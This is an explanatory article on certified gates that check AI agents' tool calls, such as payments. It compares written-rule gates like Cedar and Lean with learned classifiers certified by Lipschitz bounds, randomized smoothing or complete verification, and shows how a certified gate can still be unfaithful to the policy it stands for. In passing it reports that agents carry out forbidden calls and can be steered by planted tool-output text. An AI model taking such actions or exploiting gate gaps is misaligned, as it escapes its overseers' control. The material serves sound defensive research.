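# Why a verified gate can be unfaithful to the policy it implements

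## Policies, gates and what a certificate proves

An AI agent is a language model that can call software tools. It reads a request, proposes an action such as a refund or a payment, and sees the result before it proposes the next one. The model only produces text, which a surrounding program turns into a tool call. A gate is a component that can stop a proposed action before it takes effect, and a policy is the rule that determines which actions the agent may take in which circumstances. Some developers now want their gates to have a certificate, a mathematical proof that the gate has some stated property, as well as a good test record. But proving something about a gate doesn't prove it about the policy behind it, so a gate can have a certificate even when the corresponding claim about the policy is false.

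### Between the proposal and the action

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the usual reason for a separate gate: a model can confidently invent a harmful action, and an attacker can steer it with text planted in a tool's output, so security engineers should treat it as untrusted and put the check outside it. Telling the model the rules helps but still leaves many violations. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which tests agents against written policies, an agent carried out forbidden calls in over 98 per cent of the episodes designed to provoke them when it had not seen the policy, and in 13 to 15 per cent when it had.

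The simplest gate is a short function. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines it as a deterministic test that takes the tool's name, the arguments of the call and the current state of the database, and returns allow or reject. After a rejection, the tool does not run, and the agent receives a reason and may plan again. If the gate itself crashes, that implementation lets the call go ahead. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) instead refuses the call whenever a fact the gate needs is missing or malformed. This choice matters for any later proof, because a theorem about the function's answers does not cover what happens when the function fails to return one.

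Some policies are easier to turn into code than others. The gate that AWS made generally available in March 2026 checks each request against rules written in Cedar, a policy language. One of AWS's sample rules grants bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. This rule is an executable predicate, meaning that a computer can run it on any request and get allow or refuse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a harder case, an assistant that must never email personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but deciding whether a message contains personal information takes judgement, and no one has code that gets it right every time.

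For rules of the second sort, developers can train a classifier, called a learned gate, on labelled examples and use it in place of the policy. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent already sends each tool call through a classifier by default on most of its individual and team plans.

### A payment with two thresholds

The example used throughout comes from Delattre, Wang and Cao's *CAGE* (2026), a preprint that reports its authors' own experiments. An agent proposes to approve a payment. The gate reads a record with two fields, a risk score and the source of that score. If the score comes from a credit check, the policy allows approval for scores up to and including 0.60. If it comes from a sanctions screen, the limit is 0.52.

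Safe(z, a) equals 1 when the policy allows the proposed action a on the record z, and 0 when it does not. The gate receives the record "credit check, 0.46". Since 0.46 is below 0.60, Safe(z, a) = 1, and a gate that checks only this record approves the payment.

But the record may be slightly wrong. Software assembles it from caches and adapters, so the source label can be out of date, and the score may have moved since the last reading. Delattre and colleagues therefore want the gate to check every record that the observed one might plausibly stand for. This set is the neighbourhood of z, and its declared size is the budget. Here the budget allows one wrong label and a score shift of at most 0.10, so the neighbourhood contains every score from 0.36 to 0.56 under either label. The neighbourhood is unsafe, even though the observed record is safe, because it includes a sanctions score of 0.56,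 on which the policy forbids the payment.

The budget is an empirical claim that no proof can establish. Delattre and colleagues set theirs by injecting faults into the software that builds the records and measuring how far the fields moved. For the faults they meant to cover, 95 per cent of the score shifts were below 0.10. A wholly fabricated record, or one from a compromised source, falls outside the neighbourhood, so the certificate does not cover it.

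### A statement about every input

Most evidence about gates consists of test scores, which apply to new cases only to the extent that those cases resemble the ones tested. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. On a different collection, of synthetic attacks written to defeat it, the classifier missed 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it, and the company warns against reading that figure as the miss rate on real traffic.

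A certificate, unlike a score, is a claim about every input in a set. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) defines the standard certificate for a classifier f at an input x as a radius R such that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance R of x. The proof covers all of these infinitely many inputs without sampling any. According to *SoundnessBench* (2024), a single input in the set that lacks the certified property refutes the claim. By contrast, one more missed command would have changed Anthropic's 89 per cent by about a tenth of a point.

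That definition does not include the true label of x. It only requires the classifier's answer to stay the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

Some certificates bound the probability of an unsafe outcome. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, use logs of an agent's past actions to bound the chance that it reaches an unsafe state within a task of bounded length. They prove that, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, this chance is at most ε for any model that acts through their filter. (This ε is unrelated to the 0.10 in the payment example.) This is still a proof, but it allows some unsafe outcomes, and there is a small chance that the bound is wrong because the logs were unrepresentative. It also rests on assumptions about the environment, including that a handful of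 yes-or-no facts capture everything in the history that affects what a tool call will do next.

### Sound and complete, relative to what?

This literature often uses the terms "sound" and "complete", which come from logic. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a program that checks properties of neural networks is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A sound program can be incomplete because it sometimes returns "unknown", one of the three possible answers in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019). These properties describe the network, for instance that its output stays positive across some set, and do not involve the policy.

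People usually define a gate's soundness relative to the policy. Delattre and colleagues call a gate sound over a neighbourhood if it allows an action only when the policy allows that action on every record in the neighbourhood. Ray calls a gate sound if it never lets through a whole sequence of actions that breaks the policy. Ray's counterpart to completeness is transparency, which requires that the gate never block or alter an action in a compliant sequence.

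Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that refuses everything is sound. Baheri and Wei note that their method can always fall back on a filter that only halts the agent, which they call "safe and useless". Combining soundness with other desirable properties is harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also tying its formal terms to their real meaning and leaving the agent useful.

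A verifier can be sound and complete about a learned gate even when the gate is unsound with respect to the policy. Delattre and colleagues encountered this problem and wrote that "completeness w.r.t. the gate is not soundness w.r.t. the policy". Soundness with respect to the policy has its own conditions. Sankar and colleagues prove a theorem about the rules as they wrote and reviewed them, and it assumes that the facts reaching the gate are correct.

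### The missing premise

A learned gate like the one in *CAGE* computes a number h(z, a) from the record and the action, and allows the action if the number is positive. One could then try to prove two statements.

| About the policy | About the learned gate |
|---|---|
| For every z′ in the neighbourhood, Safe(z′, a) = 1 | For every z′ in the neighbourhood, h(z′, a) > 0 |

A decision with a proof of the left-hand statement is policy-certified. A decision with a proof of only the right-hand one is gate-certified. Both statements range over the same records, and it is easy to slide from one to the other, particularly if someone trained h to imitate Safe. The step needs a further premise:

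*For every z′ in the neighbourhood, if h(z′, a) > 0, then Safe(z′, a) = 1.*

For any record z′ in the neighbourhood, the gate certificate gives h(z′, a) > 0, and the premise then gives Safe(z′, a) = 1. The policy therefore allows the action on every record in the neighbourhood. Without the premise, the certificate implies nothing about the policy.

In the payment example, suppose training gave the gate the correct credit-check limit of 0.60 but a sanctions limit of 0.58 (an invented number) instead of the policy's 0.52. Let h be the limit minus the score. The highest score in the neighbourhood is 0.56, so h is at least 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04 under the credit-check label and 0.58 − 0.56 = 0.02 under the sanctions label. Both values are positive, so the gate certificate is correct, with no bug in the verifier and no record overlooked. Yet the neighbourhood includes sanctions scores above 0.52 and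 up to 0.56, and the policy forbids the payment at all of them.

The same failure can be described in terms of margins, where a margin is the distance from an input to the nearest input at which the decision changes. If switching the label adds no distance, the observed score of 0.46 has a margin of 0.06 under the policy and 0.12 under the gate, and the budget of 0.10 falls between them. Delattre and colleagues' fidelity condition is that the gate must never overestimate the policy's margin.

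Ordinary testing could easily miss the error. This gate disagrees with the policy only on sanctions scores above 0.52 and below 0.58. If one test record in a hundred falls in that range, its test accuracy is still 99 per cent.

The premise requires only that the policy allow every payment the gate allows. A gate that also refuses some payments the policy would allow still satisfies it, and is less useful but no less safe. Proving the premise would require the policy in a form that a verifier can handle, and Delattre and colleagues would then certify the policy directly and skip the learned gate. They use learned gates only for policies that no one has managed to write as code. Such a policy is available only through labelled cases, which can make the premise more or less believable but cannot prove it for every record in a continuous range.

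The gap is older than agent gates. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports small alterations to images that were meant to change the label a person would give. A classifier with a certified defence kept the original label on 96 of 100 altered images, as its certificate guaranteed, although people also kept the original label on some of the 100.

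### Three ways to count

The premise can fail, so we need to count the failures. In another invented example, a learned gate receives 100 proposed payments and allows a payment only when it has a gate certificate.

| What the policy does | Payments | Allowed by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Allows the payment throughout the neighbourhood | 50 | 37 |
| Allows it on the observed record, forbids it elsewhere in the neighbourhood | 30 | 2 |
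| Forbids it on the observed record | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

A false allow is an action that the gate allows and the policy forbids. Judged on the observed record, only the action in the third row is a false allow.

The certified false-allow rate is the share of certified allows for which the policy forbids the action somewhere in the neighbourhood. Here it is 3 out of 40, or 7.5 per cent. Each of the three payments has a valid gate certificate, so the rate measures how often the missing premise was false.

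Robust-safe coverage is the percentage of cases safe throughout the neighbourhood that the gate allows. Here the gate allows 37 of 50, or 74 per cent. The denominator excludes the 30 payments in the second row because any gate that is sound over the neighbourhood must refuse them. Reporting coverage exposes a gate that refuses everything, since such a gate makes no false allows but has zero coverage.

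Papers use different denominators. Ray's miss rate, for example, is the share of forbidden actions that get through, which on the observed records here is 1 out of 20, or 5 per cent. A reader who compares that with the 7.5 per cent above might think the figures describe two different gates.

### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers disagree about what developers should guarantee, and their work reflects three views. On the written-rule view, which Sankar and colleagues put into practice, the proof should be about the policy itself, so the policy has to be code and the gate has to run that code. On the learned-gate view, which Delattre and colleagues adopt for policies that no one can write as code, a proof about the classifier is worth having provided someone separately measures how well the classifier matches the policy. On the error-rate view, which Ray develops for rules that only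 a fallible judge can apply, developers give up on proving individual decisions correct and aim to guarantee a limit on how often the gate lets a violation through, under stated assumptions about the cases it will meet.

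## The case for certifying the written rule

When a policy exists as code, the gate can run it, so the gate's answer is the policy's answer. We then know without measurement that the policy allows everything the gate allows, which is the premise a learned gate lacks. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) bases agent safety on a general version of this premise. Starting from the slogan "generation is not permission", it requires that a system execute only the plans a certifier has approved, and that the certifier be sound, meaning that the policy permits every plan it approves. Every executed plan is therefore permissible. The certifier need not be complete, so it may reject some plans that the policy permits. Because the certifier must be sound, a confidence score cannot serve as a certificate.

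Theirs is a position paper, and the second requirement is one of its axioms. Someone still has to make it true of an actual gate. For a gate that runs the policy itself, the remaining questions concern ordinary software, such as whether the engine evaluates the rule correctly and receives correct facts. (Whether the rule captures what its authors intended is a separate problem, which learned gates share.)

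A written rule is also easier to review and change. A compliance officer can read it before it takes effect and object to a particular line. If the sanctions limit drops from 0.52 to 0.50, a developer changes one number in the rule. A classifier would need new labels and retraining, and its old test results would no longer apply.

### From reference monitors to Cedar

The idea predates AI agents. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every access a program attempts. He wanted it to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse completely. A short written rule can meet the last condition, which is hard to do with a neural network.

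Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before a bad one can enforce only policies whose violations happen at some definite step. Such a monitor can enforce "Never send a message after reading the secret file" but not "Every request eventually gets a reply", because at every step the reply could still come later. In 2005, Kathi Fisler and colleagues showed that software could analyse access-control policies before anyone enforced them. Their tool could check, for example, whether a policy would ever let a student assign a grade, and could list the requests on which two versions of a policy differed.

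Cedar, the language behind AWS's gate for agents, belongs to this tradition. According to *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced it, a compiler can translate Cedar policies into a decidable fragment of logic, meaning one in which a solver can always reach an answer. Each rule either permits or forbids something, and the engine allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. To compare two sets of rules, a solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. If it proves that no such request exists, the two sets agree on every possible request, including those no tester would have thought of.

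Every application that uses Cedar has to trust the engine that evaluates the rules, and that engine could contain mistakes. To address this, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024, *How We Built Cedar*) wrote a model of the engine in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved, for example, that a request matching a forbid rule is always refused. The model has 1,673 lines. The version that customers run is a separate Rust program, about nine times as long, and the proofs do not cover it. To check that the two programs agree, the team runs both on millions of random policies and requests and compares the answers. Working on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more. Six of those 21 came from comparing the production authorizer, the part that returns the decision, with its model.

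Cedar also has a fidelity gap, because the proof is about one program and another program makes the decisions. But this gap is much easier to work on than the one between a classifier and an unwritten policy. The Lean model gives the right answer to any machine-generated request, so testers never run out of labelled cases and can treat even one disagreement as a bug to fix. Developers of a classifier have only the cases that people have labelled, and they expect it to get some of them wrong.

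The proofs also cover Cedar's validator, which checks rules in advance against a description of the data. This check matters because the engine ignores any rule that fails while running, such as one that refers to a misspelt field. Ignoring a permit rule only causes extra refusals, but ignoring a forbid rule could let a forbidden request through. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that a policy the validator accepts will never cause a type error, provided that requests match the description. The validator accounts for 4,686 of their 5,714 lines of proof.

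### Finding the worst record

Cedar evaluates only the request it receives, so it would approve the payment on the record "credit check, 0.46" even if that record were slightly wrong. CAGE-Exact, the version of Delattre and colleagues' gate for executable policies, evaluates the rule over the whole neighbourhood of that record. It can do this exactly, without sampling, for policies in a restricted form that they call the affine fragment.

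Split the record into its labels s and its numerical fields x = (x₁, …, x_k). A policy is in the fragment if, for each action and each combination of labels, it allows the action exactly when a finite list of inequalities all hold, each of the form

w · x ≤ b.

Here w · x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k, and b is a limit. The weights and the limit may depend on the labels and the action. The payment policy has one numerical field and one inequality, with w = 1 and b equal to 0.60 or 0.52. A rule that multiplies two numerical fields is outside the fragment.

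Now suppose that the true values x′ may lie anywhere within distance ε of the observed x. Write x′ = x + δ, where the length ‖δ‖ is at most ε. Then

w · x′ = w · x + w · δ.

The first term is fixed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, and so at most ε‖w‖. It reaches that value when the shift uses the whole budget and points in the same direction as w, that is, when δ = εw/‖w‖. The largest possible value of w · x′ is therefore w · x + ε‖w‖, and the inequality holds everywhere in the ball if and only if

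w · x + ε‖w‖ ≤ b.

One comparison therefore checks infinitely many records. If the test passes, none of them breaks the limit. If it fails, the worst point is a record for which the policy forbids the action, so the refusal is justified. When the policy has several inequalities, each may have a different worst point. The gate tests each inequality separately, because all of them hold throughout the ball exactly when each one does.

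An invented rule with two fields illustrates the factor ‖w‖. The rule allows an action when 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 3.5. For an observed record of (0.5, 0.4), the weighted sum is 3.1, so the rule allows the action. The weights have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so with ε = 0.10 the worst case adds 0.5 and brings the sum to 3.6, which is over the limit. The record that produces this sum is (0.56, 0.48), which is 0.10 away from the observed one.

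Labels have no such shortcut, because there is no halfway point between a credit check and a sanctions screen. CAGE-Exact lists every combination of labels within the budget and runs the numerical test on each. In the tested settings, this gave 8 to 18 combinations when one label could be wrong and as many as 256 when three could be.

### The payment again

For the record "credit check, 0.46" with ε = 0.10, there are two combinations to test.

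| Source of the score | w · x + ε‖w‖ | Limit b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit check | 0.46 + 0.10 = 0.56 | 0.60 | Passes |
| Sanctions screen | 0.46 + 0.10 = 0.56 | 0.52 | Fails |

Both must pass, so the gate refuses the payment and sends it to a person for review. A gate that tested a wrong label and a shifted score separately would have approved it, because 0.46 is below 0.52 and 0.56 is below 0.60.

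This protection sends more payments to human review. The written policy approves credit-check scores up to 0.60, but CAGE-Exact approves them only up to 0.42, the sanctions limit minus the budget. Payments with scores in between go to a reviewer. Any gate that is sound over the same neighbourhood must refuse the same payments, so a better algorithm would not help. A smaller budget would reduce the number of reviews, but the developer needs fresher and more reliable data to justify it. On natural traffic, CAGE-Exact cleared 57 per cent of card-transaction decisions and 46 per cent of server-monitoring decisions without human review.

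### An exact rule on an inexact record

Delattre and colleagues also tested a gate that runs the exact rule on the observed record alone. They took 10,000 records based on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of real card transactions, and wrote a policy for Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source engine for policies written as code. On 6,032 of the records, the policy allowed the action as observed but forbade it somewhere in the neighbourhood. Any sound gate must refuse all 6,032, but this one allowed them all.

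That result was certain in advance, because the set contains only records that the rule allows as observed. CAGE-Exact's score of zero on the same records was equally certain. The experiment adds a count of such records, which depends on how the researchers chose their sample. On natural IEEE-CIS traffic, the exact gate sent 43 per cent of decisions to review, so at most 43 per cent could be of this kind. The 60 per cent in the experiment probably reflects a sample with more borderline cases than usual.

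The results for language models could have come out differently. A model with 32 billion parameters, judging the observed record, allowed 92 per cent of the 6,032 cases. When told exactly which neighbourhood to consider and asked about the worst case, it ranged from refusing everything to allowing everything, depending on which of three harmless rewordings of the instruction it was given. A few additions and comparisons would have settled every case, which is a good argument for leaving this kind of check to code.

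Nobody knows how often real agents face the problem. Delattre and colleagues wrote the two-threshold rule in the IEEE-CIS experiment. They also tested a rule they had not written, the income ceilings for a French social-housing scheme, which vary by zone. A gate that checked only the observed record granted all 1,773 applications that a wrong zone and a small income error together could make ineligible, and CAGE-Exact granted none of them. But a zone is a fact about the household, whereas the payment example needs a limit that depends on which system supplied the data. The researchers searched public policy code and registries of agent tools for documented examples of such limits and found none.

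### Does the program match the formula?

The derivation above is a proof, but a program that implements it could still have bugs. Delattre and colleagues generated 200 random policies in the fragment, with up to 12 inequalities and 8 numerical fields, and tried 1,000 records on each. They compared CAGE-Exact's decision on every record with OPA's answers at the worst points and found no mismatches in 200,000 cases. They also submitted 20 policies from outside the fragment, and CAGE-Exact rejected them all as unsupported. These rejections matter because a gate that silently approximated such a policy could, like a learned gate, be verified and still be unfaithful to the policy.

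The researchers used the formula to choose the points at which OPA evaluated each policy, so the comparison mainly tests whether the code follows the formula. They also sampled other points in each ball to look for unsafe approvals. The 200,000 cases are not fully independent, because a bug would probably affect many records under the same policy. Zero failures in 200 policies is still compatible with a fault in up to about 1.5 per cent of policies generated this way. As with Cedar, the evidence for the program comes from testing, because the mathematical proof covers only the method.

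### Written rules on running agents

Two small studies put rules of this kind in front of working agents. Both checked actual states rather than neighbourhoods.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gave an agent based on GPT-5 nine file tools in a sandbox. Before each call, a gate checked conditions written in Lean, for example that the path was inside the sandbox, that the user owned the file, or that the agent had not exceeded its deletion limit. Koomullil had planned to attack the agent with planted instructions, but GPT-5 ignored more than 95 per cent of them. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs. This tests only the gate, not how often an agent would propose such actions.

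The Lean gate blocked 12 of the 18. A conventional deny-list, which looks for forbidden patterns in the text of a command, blocked 5. Neither gate blocked any of the six legitimate deletions and other destructive actions in the harmless runs. The Lean gate's rate of 67 per cent fell short of the 95 per cent target that Koomullil had set before the experiment. The confidence interval is wide, from 44 to 89 per cent, because there were so few cases.

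Of the six misses, five were deletions within the budget of five, which the rules permitted, and the gate blocked the sixth deletion in that series. In the other miss, the attack moved a recently changed file, which the gate allowed because the rule for moving files had no condition on age. Excluding the five permitted deletions, Koomullil reports that the gate blocked 12 of 13 in-scope attacks, although the pre-registered measure used all 18. The gate allowed nothing that the written rules prohibited. Anyone reading the log could see which condition to add, which is rarely possible when a classifier misses something. Koomullil describes the accompanying Lean proof as "axiom-free", meaning that it rests on no extra assumptions, but the proof gives no assurance that a person chose the right conditions.

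The other study, *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested whether gates help an agent finish its work. It used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. The booking tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that breaks the airline's policy, and 78 per cent of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message. The study added four gates that only read the database. They checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change was within the allowance, whether a call would alter the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it.

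Adding gates raised the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2 points for the gain. A repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks on which a gate blocked an action, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. The change on the other 24 tasks was small enough to be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Because the gate checks the booking and not the conversation, the false information doesn't affect it. Gated agents solved this task in all 16 attempts, against at most 1 in 16 without gates.

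The stronger gpt-5.2 also improved, from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain starts at only 0.4 points. They tested both models on the tasks they had designed the gates for. The refusals also included an explanation, which may account for some of the improvement. A refusal doesn't guarantee a good outcome. On one task, gpt-4o-mini kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts.

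The four gates differed widely in accuracy. The researchers compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution and found that all 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. The baggage gate was mostly wrong even though it was as deterministic and readable as the others. Its mistakes were refusals of legitimate changes, so they reduced usefulness rather than safety. They were easy to find because the benchmark supplied a reference answer for each task.

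All of this depends on a rule that a program can decide from the data it has. *Reason Less, Verify More* excludes policies that call for legal interpretation or human judgement, and Delattre and colleagues reach the same limit with their card data when the policy becomes "do not approve fraud". Their dataset labels each past transaction, but no one has a formula for labelling new ones.

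## The case for certifying a learned gate

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm connecting them. A policy like "do not approve fraud" is a typical case. A developer could instead write a rough rule, such as a ban on foreign payments above a certain amount, and prove properties of it. But that rule would also only approximate the policy, and might agree with it less often than a trained classifier does.

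Even a very accurate image classifier can change its answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. A payment gate reads far fewer numbers, but it could have the same weakness. For example, it might correctly refuse a payment at a score of 0.550 but approve the same payment at 0.551. Ordinary testing could easily miss this error, while an attacker who can slightly alter a field would look for it. A certificate guarantees that no change within the perturbation budget will alter the gate's approval. The remaining errors are those where the gate is wrong across a whole neighbourhood of inputs, and these should be easier to find with labelled cases than errors at isolated points.

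### A property that needs no specification

Proving that a gate approves only legitimate payments requires a definition of "legitimate". *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the same point: "Verification presupposes a specification." Fact-checkers follow a documented professional routine, but they have no formal definition of a correct verdict for a program to check against.

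Robustness means that a classifier's answer stays the same within some distance of an input. It avoids this problem because anyone can state it for a fraud detector or an image classifier without first defining fraud or cats, and this is a large part of why it became the standard property to verify. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network also can't learn robustness from data alone, because the property covers inputs that are not in any dataset.

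Some networks do come with properties specific to their task. The networks in ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and the engineers who designed the system wrote down what the networks should do. For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A developer who could write part of a payment policy this way could verify that part on a learned gate, but it would usually be simpler to run that part as a written rule in front of the gate.

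A robustness proof should ideally cover every input the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that this set usually has no precise definition. Researchers therefore usually require robustness only in small regions around the training examples. A gate can improve on this at runtime by computing a new certificate around each incoming record.

### A limit on the slope

The first method works by limiting how quickly the gate's output can change. A function h has Lipschitz constant L if

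|h(x′) − h(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

for all x and x′. Suppose that h(x) > Lε, and take any x′ within distance ε of x. Then

h(x′) ≥ h(x) − L‖x′ − x‖ ≥ h(x) − Lε > 0.

The gate therefore allows the action at every point in the ball. CAGE-Lip is the main version of Delattre and colleagues' gate for unwritten policies. It computes h once for each combination of labels in the neighbourhood and approves the action only if the smallest value exceeds Lε.

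This requires a proven value of L. For an ordinary network, one can multiply together the maximum factors by which each layer stretches distances. But ten layers that could each double a distance give L = 1,024, and a test with such a large L would approve almost nothing. CAGE-Lip instead uses orthogonal layers, which preserve distances, with activation functions between them that never increase distances, so L is at most 1 however many layers the network has.

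In the faulty payment gate with limits of 0.60 and 0.58, h is the limit minus the score, so L = 1. At the observed score of 0.46, h is 0.14 under the credit-check label and 0.12 under the sanctions label. Both exceed 0.10, so the gate issues its certificate. If training had instead produced a gate with h half as large everywhere, that gate would make the same decisions on every record, but its values of 0.07 and 0.06 would both fail the test. A record can therefore be a safe distance from the boundary and still fail because h is too small.

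The guarantee doesn't rely on sampling or probability, and it takes a few milliseconds to compute. But the developer has to train a network of this kind, and cannot add the certificate to a classifier bought from someone else.

### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing, the method behind CAGE-RS, works on any gate that the developer can run. Delattre and colleagues take the technique from 2019 work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. Smoothing replaces the gate's single answer on a record with the share of slightly altered copies of that record that the gate would allow.

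Let g be the original gate, and let p(x) be the probability that g allows the record x + η, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each numerical field. Suppose p(x) = p, and x then moves by a distance ε. We want to know how far the probability could fall below p.

It falls furthest if the gate's refusals all lie on the side towards which the record is moving. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart, implies that the worst possible gate has a straight boundary at right angles to the move. Such a gate allows a noisy copy whenever the noise in the direction of the move is below some cutoff t. Since it allows copies with probability p, the cutoff must be t = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. After the move, the noise has to be below t − ε, which happens with probability

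Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

No other gate with the same p can fall further, so this is a lower bound for all of them. The bound also holds for smaller moves, which do less damage.

The true p is unknown, so CAGE-RS runs the gate on 2,000 noisy copies for each combination of labels, counts the approvals and computes a lower confidence bound for p. It puts that bound into the formula and approves the action only if the result is at least 0.90 for every combination. With σ = 0.10 and ε = 0.10, the ratio ε/σ is 1. A lower bound of 0.995 then gives Φ(2.58 − 1), or about 0.94, which passes, while a lower bound of 0.95 gives about 0.74, which fails.

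This certifies the smoothed gate, which is a different, more cautious classifier than the original. When the boundary is straight, a record must be at least ε + σΦ⁻¹(0.90), or about 0.228, from it to be approved. In the payment example, even a gate with exactly correct limits would approve scores only up to about 0.29 after smoothing, whereas CAGE-Exact approves them up to 0.42.

The number of copies also limits what the method can approve. With eight label combinations, even a gate that allowed all 2,000 copies under each one would get a final value of only about 0.947, so an approval threshold of 0.95 would rule out every approval. Delattre and colleagues measured zero coverage at that threshold in all three of their test domains.

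Smoothing has a further problem over a long deployment. Each certificate holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, so there is a chance of up to 0.1 per cent that unlucky noise produced an invalid one. For a single payment this may be acceptable. Over 1,000 decisions, however, adding up these chances gives a limit of 100 per cent, which is no guarantee at all. (An invalid certificate doesn't necessarily mean a bad payment, since the record may be safe anyway.)

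To keep the total chance of any failure below 1 per cent over a million decisions, each decision may have a failure chance of only one in a hundred million. With 2,000 copies and eight label combinations, that limit reduces the number of refusals the gate can tolerate per combination from about six to none. In a finance test by Delattre and colleagues, coverage fell from 12 per cent with no correction to 3.5 per cent for a deployment of 1,000 decisions and 0.5 per cent for a million. Drawing more copies when needed raised coverage to between 22 and 29 per cent, but took 4 to 16 times as much sampling. CAGE-Lip covered 64 per cent on the same task, and this figure holds for a deployment of any length because its proof has no failure probability to add up.

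### Searching for a counterexample

The third method searches the neighbourhood for a record that the gate refuses. If a complete search finds none, the gate is certified. Mixed-integer programming makes a complete search possible for networks built from the common activation y = max(0, z), where z is a neuron's input and y its output.

Suppose we know that z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Add a variable t that must be either 0 or 1, and require

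y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ut, y ≤ z − l(1 − t).

If t = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = z. If t = 0, the first and third force y = 0. Together, the four conditions describe the neuron exactly. Writing every neuron this way turns the network into a set of linear conditions with some yes-or-no variables, and a solver can look for the smallest value of h in the neighbourhood. A positive minimum proves that the gate allows the action throughout the neighbourhood. Otherwise, the solver returns a record on which the gate refuses it. Because a ball has a curved surface, Delattre and colleagues enclose it in a slightly larger flat-sided shape. Their version may therefore occasionally refuse an action that it could have certified.

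Branch and bound, which many current verifiers use, organises the same search differently. The verifier first replaces each neuron's bend with straight lines above and below it, which gives a quick but loose lower bound on h. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. The verifier keeps splitting until every case has a positive bound or one yields a counterexample.

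Either approach settles the question given enough time, but each split can double the number of cases, so 20 undecided neurons could produce more than a million. Delattre and colleagues compared all three methods on a task whose labels came from Open Policy Agent.

| Method | Robust-safe coverage | Time per record |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz margin | 32–37% | 7–17 ms |
| Smoothing with 10,000 copies | 32–34% | 61–132 ms |
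| Complete verification | 100% | about 1,700 ms |

The full coverage in the last row suggests that the gate was right about every case that was safe throughout its neighbourhood. The faster tests rejected about two-thirds of these cases because the gate's learned margins were too small, as with the halved payment gate. Delattre and colleagues use complete verification only offline, to find out why a gate approves so little. Their language model took about 2.5 seconds to generate its output, so complete verification might be fast enough to use live for a small gate and an expensive action.

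On natural traffic, most of which is not safe throughout its neighbourhood, the learned versions approved only 2 to 14 per cent of decisions without human review. The exact version approved far more, 57 and 46 per cent, although the figures come from different datasets. A developer who can write the policy as code therefore has little reason to use a learned gate.

### How far the verifiers reach

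The annual competition for neural network verifiers shows what these searches can handle today. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines branch and bound with fast bounds computed on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which two developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, came second with 3,108.

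A success rate of 94 per cent is impressive, but the competition doesn't sample the networks that companies deploy. Researchers propose the problems, and the participating teams vote on which to include in the main track. Many problems are easy, and a deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple solved 1,551. The networks range from ACAS Xu's, with 300 neurons, to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems use that classifier. The two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, have only two or three layers.

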